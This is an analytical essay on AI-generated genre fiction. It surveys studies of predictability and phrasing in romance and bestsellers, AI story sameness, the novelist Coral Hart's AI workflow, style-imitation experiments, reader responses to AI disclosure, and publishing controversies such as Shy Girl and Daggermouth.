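Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Good Books are Complex Matters*, used the same collection of novels and also studied emotional arcs, which they traced by scoring each sentence as positive or negative. Bestsellers had more self-similar arcs, meaning that the pattern of ups and downs looked more alike over short and long stretches. They also had a more varied vocabulary than prize-listed novels, which doesn't fit the idea that popular fiction is simpler in every way. A classifier using all the features classified novels as bestsellers or not with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

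Neither study separates romance from thrillers, and a twentieth-century bestseller list is a poor proxy for formula fiction. Johnson (2025), in *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction*, compared 208 romances, 231 mysteries, 222 science fiction novels and 191 literary novels that had won or been shortlisted for prizes. Romances were the easiest to read, with sentences averaging 13.4 words against 16.7 in the literary novels. But the literary novels, despite their reputation for complex structure, progressed more linearly through their material than any of the three genres. A linear story isn't necessarily predictable, since an author can tell an unfamiliar story in chronological order.

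Johnson also measured how similar the books in each group were in content. The method averages the meanings of the words in each book, then measures how far that average is from the group's centre. The average distance was 0.0050 for romance and for mystery, 0.0055 for literary fiction and 0.0062 for science fiction. Romances were therefore only about 9% closer to their group's centre than the literary prize novels were to theirs. The calculation ignores word order, so two books that use mostly the same words but have opposite endings would look nearly identical.

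None of these studies adequately tests whether formula fiction is more predictable. A better test would take romances, thrillers and literary novels from the same years and measure how predictable their wording is with a language model that wasn't trained on any of them. It would also ask readers at several points in each book to predict what happens next. So far, the claim that romance is more regular than literary fiction is well supported for the ending and for ease of reading, but much less so for everything else.

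### Rare expressions in bestsellers

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book consists of rare phrases that also appear in other books, which is different from surprisal. They count an expression of five or more words as rare if it appears in no more than five volumes in the Google Books index and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the web. The web condition removes phrases in common use, and the index omits the books being tested, so a book can't match itself.

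Coverage is the percentage of a book's words that belong to at least one such expression. One example from the AI books is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water". If those nine words were the only match in a 100-word passage, the passage's coverage would be 9%. A word shared by two overlapping expressions counts only once.

Mean coverage was 19.1% in fiction that had won or been nominated for a major literary award, 37.2% in self-published bestsellers with no AI text, and 41.6% in bestsellers with substantial AI text, with 200 books in each group. Among the 50 highest-earning bestsellers of each kind, coverage was 45.0% in those with substantial AI text and 37.7% in those with none, a wider gap than in the full groups.

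Bestsellers share more distinctive phrasing with existing books than award fiction does, and most of this difference isn't due to AI. The gap between award fiction and bestsellers without AI text is about 18 points, four times the gap between bestsellers with and without AI text. This fits the idea that popular authors draw on a common stock of phrases. But the award books also came from different publishers and were edited differently, and the averages combine romance with every other genre.

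Among the bestsellers with substantial AI text, coverage rose by 7.6 points for each tenfold increase in revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no clear rise among the other bestsellers, though the difference between the two trends could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't show that familiar phrasing sells books, since the highest-earning writers may also differ in their covers, advertising or choice of story.

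The measure doesn't show that anyone copied a particular book. Two writers can independently make the same comparison between a stomach and a fish, and a model can assemble it from common parts. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they can't trace a passage to a specific title. They also note that a distinctive phrase needn't be human-written, so some of the matching volumes may contain AI text too.

High coverage also doesn't mean that a plot is predictable. Two thrillers could tell the same story without sharing one rare phrase. High coverage doesn't mean low surprisal either, because the measure excludes the most common clichés, which appear all over the web. A novel written entirely in such clichés would score close to zero, as would a novel in which every phrase was new.

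### Sameness in AI stories

Researchers noticed early on that AI can improve individual stories while making them more alike. *Style over Story* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Doshi and Hauser as evidence of this loss of collective diversity. Newer studies use stronger models and cover plots as well as phrasing.

The largest study is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). It used a model to work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the human originals, that made 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as whether it jumps around in time and whether the hero's choices determine the outcome.

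The AI plots were tidier. About 79% had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones, and the narrator spelled out the theme in 77%, compared with 52%. The human stories also had rarer combinations of features. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the rarest story in the collection, they averaged 0.71 and the AI stories 0.49. Part of this gap arises because five of every six stories were AI-written, which gave each AI story more near neighbours. But the human stories also lay about 22% farther from their own group's average, a measure that doesn't depend on group size. The prompts may also have widened the difference, since a summary of a story's premise can leave out whatever made it odd.

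D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested plots more directly. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum where amateurs post stories, and had ten models write stories from the same prompts. Each comparison meant picking which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a reference story. Human judges did a sample of 100 comparisons, and an automatic method that agreed with them 82% of the time did the rest.

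When one of the two candidates came from the same model as the reference, it was closer to the reference between 80% and 90% of the time for most of the larger models. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, the human candidate was closer only 30.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Human stories tended to be closer to AI stories than to one another because the models seem to write stories near the middle of the range that human stories cover. The stories were only 200 to 300 words long, and longer plots might diverge more.

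D K and Hatzel also tried to get more varied output by telling the models what to avoid and by raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. Neither helped much, so a program can produce less predictable wording and still tell much the same story.

This sameness differs from the formula of a genre. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models given simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half contained a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. That name was about 900 times as frequent in the AI stories as in a collection of recent novels. Lighthouse keepers are not stock characters in romance or crime fiction.

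The eleven words were also rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3, one of the few models with public training data. They were somewhat more common in its post-training data, the smaller set of examples used to turn a text predictor into a chatbot, but fewer than 4% of the stories there contained any of them. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that models reproduce whatever is most common in their training text. Post-training seems to amplify a few patterns far beyond their share of the data, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training makes models' writing more predictable in general.

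Models can also be more uniform than a genre requires. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of Chinese genre fiction, several models continued the same opening. Nearly all the stories followed the same narrative steps in the same way. According to the paper, human writers who follow an established plot tend to use a wider range of steps.

This sameness matters little to a reader who buys one novel a year, because a typical story may be just what she wants. But if AI novels resemble one another as closely as these short stories do, a romance reader who finishes two a week will keep meeting the same characters and plot turns. Such readers may tolerate any one book that falls slightly short, but they would also be the first to notice that the books all fall short in the same way.

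## Whether a model can write a genre novel that readers like

Coral Hart, a pseudonymous novelist in Cape Town, is one of the few authors who write novels with AI and will talk about it in public. She described her methods to the news agency AFP in an interview that The Straits Times published as *370 books in 20 months* (2026). When she started using AI in early 2025, she had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without it. Harlequin and Mills & Boon had published her before then, according to Slashdot's *Romance Publishing Has an AI Problem*, a summary of a New York Times report from February 2026. By October 2026 she had published 371 titles with AI, many of them romances.

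### From tropes to a finished book

Hart says that asking a chatbot for a novel with no further instructions produces "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". She first researches what a particular group of readers wants, then decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines. For a small-town romance between a vet and her former husband, the tropes might be a second chance at love and a snowstorm that traps the couple in one house. The outline might specify that he finds an unsent letter in chapter nine and doesn't mention it until chapter fourteen. Authors can also buy kits of ready-made outlines and scene beats (notes on what happens in each scene) from Hart's coaching business, according to Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable*, which is highly critical of her.

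When Hart started, she could draft only a paragraph at a time, usually with two or three prompts. She spent three months learning the models and building a system around them. By early 2026 she could generate a book in 45 minutes. Her system now drafts the whole novel in one sequence, and she switches between models according to what each does well.

The first draft is usually poor. Hart runs it through a model for a developmental edit, which deals with plot, pacing and character rather than individual sentences. She then runs it through again to fix dropped plot threads, flat middles and changes in a character's eye colour. A human proofreader removes any remaining signs of AI and rewrites some passages. A model can also produce the cover and sales description. Amazon accepts up to ten new books a week from one person, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

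Hart's output has stayed at about 18 books a month even though the models have improved a good deal. She published just over 200 in 2025 and about 170 in the first ten months of 2026. Drafting 18 books at 45 minutes each takes less than 14 hours, so faster drafting can't save her much time. If each novel runs to 50,000 words, the proofreader needs 60 hours just to read 18 of them at 250 words a minute, before any rewriting.

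Hart still has to plan every chapter, so the formula alone doesn't give the model enough instruction, and she had written dozens of novels before she used a chatbot. Her case is good evidence that a model can multiply the output of someone who knows the genre, but weaker evidence that it could do without her. She has taught her method to other people (more than 1,600 by the count she gave the New York Times, several hundred according to AFP), and the books by those who had never published a novel would be a better test.

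### What 250 copies a title amounts to

By her own account, Hart published her 2025 romances under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies in total, or roughly 250 per book. Aftermath argued that such a business works only if the author doesn't care whether the books are good. It also noted that Hart sells courses and software to would-be AI authors, so a reputation for success is worth money to her whatever the novels earn.

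Sales of 250 copies would be dismal for a novel that took six months to write. At $2.99 per ebook, they earn the author about $450 after Amazon's deductions, so 200 such titles earn about $90,000. That is close to the six-figure income Hart said she had made from them, and payments for pages read in Kindle Unlimited could account for the rest.

Her more recent figures are harder to reconcile with these. In October 2026 she estimated that she had sold over a million books in digital, print and audio, and had earned more than $1 million so far that year. If the million copies were all of AI titles, the average would be about 2,700 a title, more than ten times the 2025 average. The total may include books she wrote before she used AI, some of which a large romance publisher released.

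Even accurate sales figures would be poor evidence that readers enjoyed the books, because people buy a novel before they read it. Hart says readers return rubbish, but a merely disappointed reader may not bother. She can avoid that pen name in future, but she won't recognise Hart's next book under another one. Amazon could settle this with data on how many subscribers finish each book and how many go on to another by the same pen name.

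Aftermath reported that most of the books listed under Coral Hart on Goodreads had ratings of one or two stars. These ratings aren't strong evidence of whether readers like her novels, because Hart had retired that pen name and kept her current ones secret, and people angry about AI can rate a book without reading it. She says she has received tens of thousands of hate messages.

### Banter, sex scenes and slow burn

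Hart's complaints about the models changed during 2026. She works mainly with ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok.

| Part of the novel | Her view in early 2026 | Her view in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Claude's was the most elegant | Models had improved, but ChatGPT was still "terrible" |
| Banter and dialogue | Claude was terrible at sexy banter | ChatGPT was "really good at dialogue" |
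| Sex scenes | Grok and another program, NovelAI, wrote rushed, mechanical ones | Grok was good at them, Claude still wasn't |
| Slow-burn tension | Chatbots in general struggled | No verdict |
| Continuity | No verdict | First drafts still needed repair |

These are one author's impressions, and by October she was preparing to launch Authorythm, a program for AI authors, which gave her a reason to emphasise progress. Still, the improvement in sex scenes is plausible.

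Slow burn, in which attraction builds over many chapters before the couple act on it, may be the harder problem to solve. The author has to keep two people apart for two hundred pages without boring anyone, and let readers see feelings that the characters won't admit to. Models seem inclined to spell things out instead, given Russell and colleagues' finding that AI narrators are more likely to state a story's theme explicitly. The improvements that Hart listed in October were in prose, syntax and sentence structure, which don't solve the problem of pacing a romance.

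Rompoti, another romance author in the New York Times report, had a plus-size heroine, and the model brought up the woman's weight in every scene, at one point having a chair groan when she sat down. This probably happened because the model's input for each scene included the character notes. A human novelist also knows her heroine's weight but doesn't feel she has to mention it in every scene.

### Imitating a named author

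In 2025, readers of *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a fantasy romance by Lena McDonald, found a chatbot's reply in the middle of a steamy scene in chapter three. It read "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style", referring to another fantasy romance writer. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* reports that the sentence was gone from the copy its reporter bought, but screenshots remain in reviews on Amazon and Goodreads. It wasn't the first slip of this kind that year.

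Such accidents expose only careless authors, so they can't show how common the practice is. In at least one case, the model had apparently already written a competent scene, and the author asked it to redo the scene in a particular rival's style. Romance writers evidently have individual styles that other people think worth copying, even though their books all end the same way.

The main experiment on this kind of imitation used literary authors. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared language models with 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Both imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, in passages of up to 450 words. Each assignment included twenty sample excerpts, a description of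 the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen, based on a real passage by that author. The writers chose whom to imitate, took as long as they liked and earned $75 per passage.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. The first was prompting, in which they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same assignment as the writers. The second was fine-tuning, in which they trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the list. They bought the ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's prose. They left the passages behind the test assignments out of the training data, so the model couldn't have memorised them during fine-tuning.

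Readers saw a human and an AI passage side by side without being told which was which. The 28 writers took part as expert judges, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain took part as general readers. Both groups chose which passage was better written or, when also shown the original author's passage, which was closer to its style.

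| How often readers chose the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompting, closeness of style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning, closeness of style | 74% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuning are the paper's own estimates, and those for prompting are calculated from its odds ratios. Odds ratios can make these preferences sound larger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.74 ÷ 0.26, or 2.85, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 0.26 ÷ 0.74, or 0.35. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 8.

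Fine-tuning seems to work partly by removing clichés. Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between how machine-like a passage scored on the detector Pangram and how little the MFA-trained readers liked it. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so counts of AI books that rely on it could miss nearly all of those written with fine-tuned models.

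General readers barely agreed with one another about writing quality. In the prompting condition, their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the choices behind the 57% preference for AI may therefore have been close to coin tosses with a slight lean towards AI, so the figure doesn't show that 57% of the public likes AI prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a similar lean in a New York Times quiz, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI text.

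Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the same passages by taking the majority vote of three experts or five lay judges on each pair, and looked at the judges' reasons. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was only prompted, but preferred the AI passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the emotion felt earned.

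Lay readers' preference for easy prose matters more for romance than for fiction like Wallace's. Romances had the shortest sentences of the four kinds of fiction that Johnson compared, and a model that writes clearly by default is already close to what many romance readers want. But the general readers in this experiment weren't romance readers. Someone who has read a hundred enemies-to-lovers novels is also an expert, and may judge a new one more harshly than an MFA graduate who has read only a few.

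Some weeks later, 21 of the writers gave interviews, after learning which of the passages they preferred came from a machine. Some had little confidence left. One said they had perhaps been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have picked the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another, who had expected to be able to tell the difference, was "pretty horrified".

### Cost

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Generating the text accounts for only about $3 of the $81, so another 100,000 words in the same style would cost about $3.

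At $1.79 a copy, an author recovers the $81 machine cost after 46 sales and the $25,000 human fee after about 14,000. Hart's average of 250 copies would cover the machine cost more than five times over but less than 2% of the human fee. The low machine cost is a large part of why someone can make a living from books that few people buy. The comparison leaves out the planning, editing and proofreading that turn raw text into a novel, and Hart's routine suggests that these take most of the time.

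### If an unusual style can be copied too

The fine-tuned passages did better than the human imitations on writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors, a group that included Lydia Davis and Han Kang, who aren't known for formula writing. The amount of text available from each author made little difference. An unusual style is rare in a model's general training text, but fine-tuning supplies as much of it as the author has published. At least for sentences, regularity and abundance don't seem to be what makes writing easy to copy, which weakens the argument that formula writers are at risk because their work is easy to copy.

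One reply from defenders of the argument is that the models beat only other imitators, not the authors themselves. The researchers couldn't use the original passages for comparison because readers might have recognised them or looked them up. An MFA student's imitation of Marilynne Robinson is probably a good deal worse than Robinson, and the student might also have written better in her own style. The fine-tuning results also rest on only 30 AI passages, one for each author, each compared with three human-written passages.

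A stronger reply is that every assignment described the events of the passage in order, down to the narrator's thoughts. The assignment for a passage in the style of Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, described the narrator repeatedly watching footage of a woman leaping from the burning North Tower and seeing courage in her. The model had to supply the words, but Moshfegh had already thought of the scene and chosen it as the ending of her novel about a woman trying to sleep for a year.

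Models still plot stories differently from people. Russell and colleagues trained classifiers on narrative choices, excluding surface style, and could still distinguish AI stories from human ones. Fine-tuning on short passages may not fix this, because a 650-word passage contains very little of a novel's structure.

The experiment also had no formula novelists to compare with the stylists. The closest were Stephen King and Octavia Butler, who were among the 20 authors the researchers imitated using only prompting. A fine-tuned imitation of a romance novelist might have won 95% of the time, in which case formula would still make writing easier to copy. The results show that a distinctive style offers little protection, but not whether formula writers are easier to copy than literary ones.

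A test with genre authors gave a similar result on even shorter pieces. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by ChatGPT and four by human authors (himself, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron), who together have sold about 15 million books. Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, reported that readers as a group correctly identified three stories as human or AI, got three wrong and couldn't decide on two. The AI stories had the higher average rating, and the top-rated story was by AI. In *So ... is AI writing any good?* (2025), he recalled that the authors did better overall in a similar contest in 2023, although AI wrote two of the three highest-rated pieces.

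Lawrence didn't present this as a rigorous test. About 3,000 people voted on the first story and only 1,129 rated the last, so the ratings came from different groups of readers. The human authors usually write long series and had little practice with very short stories. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, said that the human stories were mostly terrible too and that only one of the eight, by a human, was competently written. Beating such stories therefore shows little, even though good novelists wrote them.

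Lawrence chose this length because he expected machines to catch up first in very short fiction. He thought humans would clearly have won with 20,000-word novellas. That was in August 2025, and models have since become much better at long work. But he was right that length changes the task. A reader of a 350-word story doesn't need to care about anyone in it, while a romance depends on the reader caring about its characters for several hours.

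*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) offers some evidence about prose in longer passages. In the study, 15 avid readers compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word excerpts, about 30 book pages, from Japanese, Polish and French novels. When they read straight through, as they would read a published book, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. They preferred it in 522 of 772 comparisons, or 68%, when they compared the texts closely, chunk by chunk. They also had trouble telling which version was the machine's. The machine's prose therefore held up reasonably well over thirty pages, but the plot and characters were the original author's in both versions, so the study didn't test whether a model could invent them.

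A narrower version of the argument survives these replies. A model can imitate almost anyone's sentences, but a novel also needs a plot that holds together for 300 pages. A formula should help with that, because whoever prompts the model has less to invent and the model has less to get wrong. A literary novelist can't take the plot from a formula. On this view, romance writers are easier to replace because of their formulaic outlines, and the predictability of their prose hardly matters. Hart's experience only partly supports this, since she still outlines each chapter and repairs the flat middles afterwards.

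Some readers are content with much less than a finished novel. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users produced much of it. One type, which the paper calls "infinite story demanders", kept asking for variations on the same or similar stories over long periods. These people know that a machine is writing, and repetition doesn't put them off. They can also change whatever they dislike, which someone who buys a novel can't do. It is unknown how many of them would otherwise have bought a book, but if some would have, every author loses those sales, including those who use AI.

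### How other authors use AI

Hart isn't typical even of authors who use AI. In 2025 BookBub, a company that promotes ebooks, surveyed 1,229 authors. Of these, 94% had self-published at least one book, and 59% wrote romance or romantic comedy, often alongside other genres. About 45% were using generative AI, 48% weren't and didn't intend to, and the other 7% weren't yet but thought they might.

Research was the most common use, at 81% of those who used AI, followed by marketing materials and by outlining or plotting. One respondent had a model draft passages and then accepted or rejected each one, and another gave it spreadsheets of advertising costs. Holloway's *BookBub Survey Finds Indie Authors Divided on AI Use* reports that more than half used it for editing and almost half for cover art. It also says that more than half of all the authors surveyed used it for writing, but if only 45%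 used AI at all, that figure must refer to the users, which makes it roughly a quarter of all respondents. This is consistent with the New York Times figure quoted by Slashdot, that about a third of respondents used AI for plotting, outlining or writing.

Among the authors who didn't use AI, 84% said it was unethical, mostly because developers had trained models on books without paying for them. Only about a fifth thought it did the work badly. Many of these authors could presumably produce books faster with a model but choose not to, so a model's abilities are a poor guide to how many people will use it.

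The British novelists whom Collett surveyed were much more hostile. According to the University of Cambridge, 97% were extremely negative about AI writing whole novels and 87% about it writing even short sections, while about 20% used it to look up information. The difference could come from genre, but it could as easily come from how the two groups work. Self-published authors also handle their own marketing and cover design, and can use a model for those jobs without using it to write the novel. Separate results for romance writers would help decide between these explanations, but BookBub didn't publish them.

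In BookBub's survey, 74% of the authors who used AI didn't tell their readers. Some saw no need to because they had used it only for research or social media posts. One compared using AI to hiring a ghostwriter, whom many authors don't mention either. Hart discloses her use of AI only where a sales platform requires it.

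## What changes when readers know who wrote the book

Readers who buy an AI-written novel usually don't know that it is one. Coral Hart now advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Dibia points out that none of the novels in which Chakrabarty and colleagues detected substantial AI text disclosed it. Sales of such books show that buyers accept them when they think a person wrote them, but buyers might not if they knew about the AI.

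### The same story under two labels

Researchers can measure how knowing who wrote a text affects readers by giving everyone the same text and changing only what they say about its author. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this with samples written by ChatGPT in 16 experiments with 27,491 people, which they report in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People who believed that AI had written a sample, or helped to, rated it 6.2% lower on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. On a seven-point scale, that would lower a story's rating from 5 to about 4.7. The researchers tried making the AI seem more human and presenting it as a person's collaborator, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. Readers seemed to rate the work lower mainly because they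 found it less authentic.

Those experiments ended in June 2024. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two 200-word stories by Anthropic's Claude and found no reliable penalty for the AI label. The average rating out of seven was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 when there was no label. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 4%, not far from the 6.2% in the larger set of experiments, and the study was too small to detect an effect of that size, so the two results are compatible. Oddly, the stories did worst with no label, which suggests that much of the variation was chance.

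The labels had a much larger effect on how much work people thought a story had taken. The typical guess was 148 minutes for a human author and 6 for an AI, and people who guessed higher also tended to enjoy the story more. But 43 of the 300 people recruited couldn't correctly recall what the label said about the author, although it appeared directly above a very short story. Shoppers would probably overlook a small notice on a sales page even more often.

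In *Bot or not*, a Villanova University study, 1,498 adults read a story by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers rated the AI story as better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they thought a person had written. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed were human-written, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Someone who buys an AI novel without being told that AI wrote it is in much the same position as the readers who gave those ratings.

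*Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, describes a similar preference for texts labelled as human-written among 556 people who compared imitations of literary styles. The preference was 2.5 times as strong in language models that judged the same texts.

### What people pay

Lower ratings don't necessarily mean lower sales. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Half the readers thought Brown had written it, and half knew ChatGPT had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw set the actual price, so nobody could gain by offering less than the ending was worth to them.

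Readers who knew AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did, a modest but clear difference. Both groups offered about 18 cents, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and the time they were willing to work differed by less than 2%. Afterwards, 36.6% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even among them the AI label barely changed the offers. Johnson said in The Bowdoin Orient's *Creative machine* (2026) that they had found this troubling.

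The result is weaker than it looks. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If the label had worked only through the ratings, it should have lowered offers by about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8), which the experiment probably wasn't precise enough to rule out. The readers were also halfway through and presumably wanted to know what happened, a motive that a shopper who sees an AI label before page one doesn't have.

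Evidence from real spending points the other way. In August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose AI use. Using a difference-in-differences comparison, Wang and Liang (2026) estimated in *How to Disclose?* that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. The fall was larger for projects that relied more on AI, and smaller when creators explained in detail what they had used it for.

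Before the rule, however, creators mentioned AI only if they wanted to, perhaps as a selling point. Afterwards they all had to, so the AI projects before and after may have differed in other ways. Kickstarter backers also pay before the product exists and depend on the creator to finish it. A novel on sale is already finished, and a Kindle Unlimited subscriber can abandon it at no extra cost. An AI label could therefore have a much smaller effect on romance sales than on Kickstarter funding.

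Complaints about AI are a poor guide to what people buy. Dibia examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling non-fiction and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of them. Half the critical reviews of the most suspected book mentioned AI, but the book still averaged 4.1 stars. On Steam, a computer game shop that shows buyers whether a game uses AI, *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more criticism of AI in negative reviews of games with AI disclosures. But people write reviews after buying, so neither study measures how many potential customers decided not to buy.

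### Names, series and fans

Romance and fantasy readers value more than the text of a book. They can judge roughly how good a new book will be from its author's name, which becomes more useful as more books go on sale. Series readers want to know what happens to characters they already care about, and they can't learn that from a stranger's imitation of the next book. Some readers write to authors, subscribe to their newsletters or queue to have books signed. Readers also discuss books with one another, often on BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to reading, which they can't do with a novel that a chatbot wrote for only one of them.

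Well-known authors have reasons to protect this relationship. Ilona Andrews is the joint pen name of a married couple who write fantasy. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that their publisher, Tor, withdrew the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me* after two artists' comments on Instagram led it to find AI in the art. Both the couple's contract and the art contract banned AI. The couple now plan to ask for the working files of every picture they commission.

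A familiar name doesn't guarantee an income, though. Jess Michaels has published 117 historical romances since 1999 and had ten USA Today bestsellers. The Week's *When bots write books* reports that her sales have fallen so far that she is thinking of giving up, and that she blames AI-assisted imitators for flooding the market. One author's experience can't show whether AI caused the drop. Still, loyal fans clearly weren't enough to maintain her income. Someone who reads two romances a week also reads plenty of other authors, and new readers have to find Michaels before they can become loyal to her.

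AI authors can build reader loyalty too. Hart's 2025 romances average nine or ten per pen name, enough for a series or two each, and a model can also write the newsletter. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants tended to think that the pictures they liked were made by people, whether or not they were. If readers behave the same way, those who enjoy the books will probably assume that the author is a person.

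Publishers sold books under names other than the writer's long before AI. Several ghostwriters wrote the Nancy Drew mysteries under the invented name Carolyn Keene. V. C. Andrews died in 1986, but novels by Andrew Neiderman have come out under her name ever since. Readers were loyal to these names because they expected a certain kind of book, and a model might be able to write that kind of book. Unlike a model, the ghostwriters were paid for their work, and they may now be among the easiest writers to replace because readers never knew about them.

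### *Shy Girl* and *Daggermouth*

Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, in February 2025. Hachette bought it and released it in Britain that November. Readers complained that the style was repetitive, and The Week counted "sharp" or "sharply" 159 times in 247 pages. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American edition after The New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use, as Somers (2026) reported in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*. It also withdrew the British edition. A test by Max Spero, founder of the company behind the AI detector Pangram, had suggested that 78% of the text was AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

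Ballard denied using AI herself and said someone she had asked to edit the book had used it. She told The New York Times that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do", and said she would take legal action against the editor. Hachette said it had reviewed the book thoroughly but made no definitive statement about how she wrote it, according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026). One critic quoted in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) thought Hachette had condemned her without letting her defend herself.

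H. M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance, was the best-known self-published success of the past year, according to Holloway. Simon & Schuster signed Wolfe to a seven-figure, two-book deal. On 27 July 2026 The Atlantic reported that a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had found signs of AI text in the novel, based on Pangram's results and the number of rare expressions the novel shared with other books. Wolfe denied it. The hardcover came out the next day, and the publisher appeared to be standing by her, according to Warner's *Book Publishing Doesn’t Know What It Thinks About AI*. *AI book witch hunt* (2026), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes BookTok users attacking the article and defending Wolfe.

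Wolfe may have fared better for reasons other than her fans' support. Simon & Schuster had only a day to react, with the books already printed, while Hachette still had time to stop its American edition of *Shy Girl*. The evidence against the two novels may also have differed in strength. Buyers didn't force the decision in either case, and *Shy Girl* lost its publisher before American sales could show whether readers minded.

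The same week, Jerry Falade, an author without an established readership, lost more. Fourteen publishers had bid for his first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a Macmillan imprint had agreed to pay over $2 million. The deal collapsed after Falade's agents told the publisher they could no longer support the book because of concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI only for research and that the cancellation was racially motivated.

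### False accusations

AI-detection software can't settle a case like Ballard's because it can't determine who used the chatbot. She doesn't deny that *Shy Girl* contains AI text, but she denies putting it there.

Detectors also differ a good deal. Suppose a publisher screens 1,000 manuscripts, 50 of which contain a lot of AI text, and its detector catches 48 of them. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, which Pangram's maker claims, the detector would probably flag no innocent author. With a rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag 19 of the other 950 manuscripts, so more than a quarter of the flagged authors would be innocent. The Week describes an aspiring novelist, Antonio Bricio, who ran into this problem with another detector. Originality.ai rated his manuscript as certainly AI, then rated it as entirely human after he deleted a few sentences.

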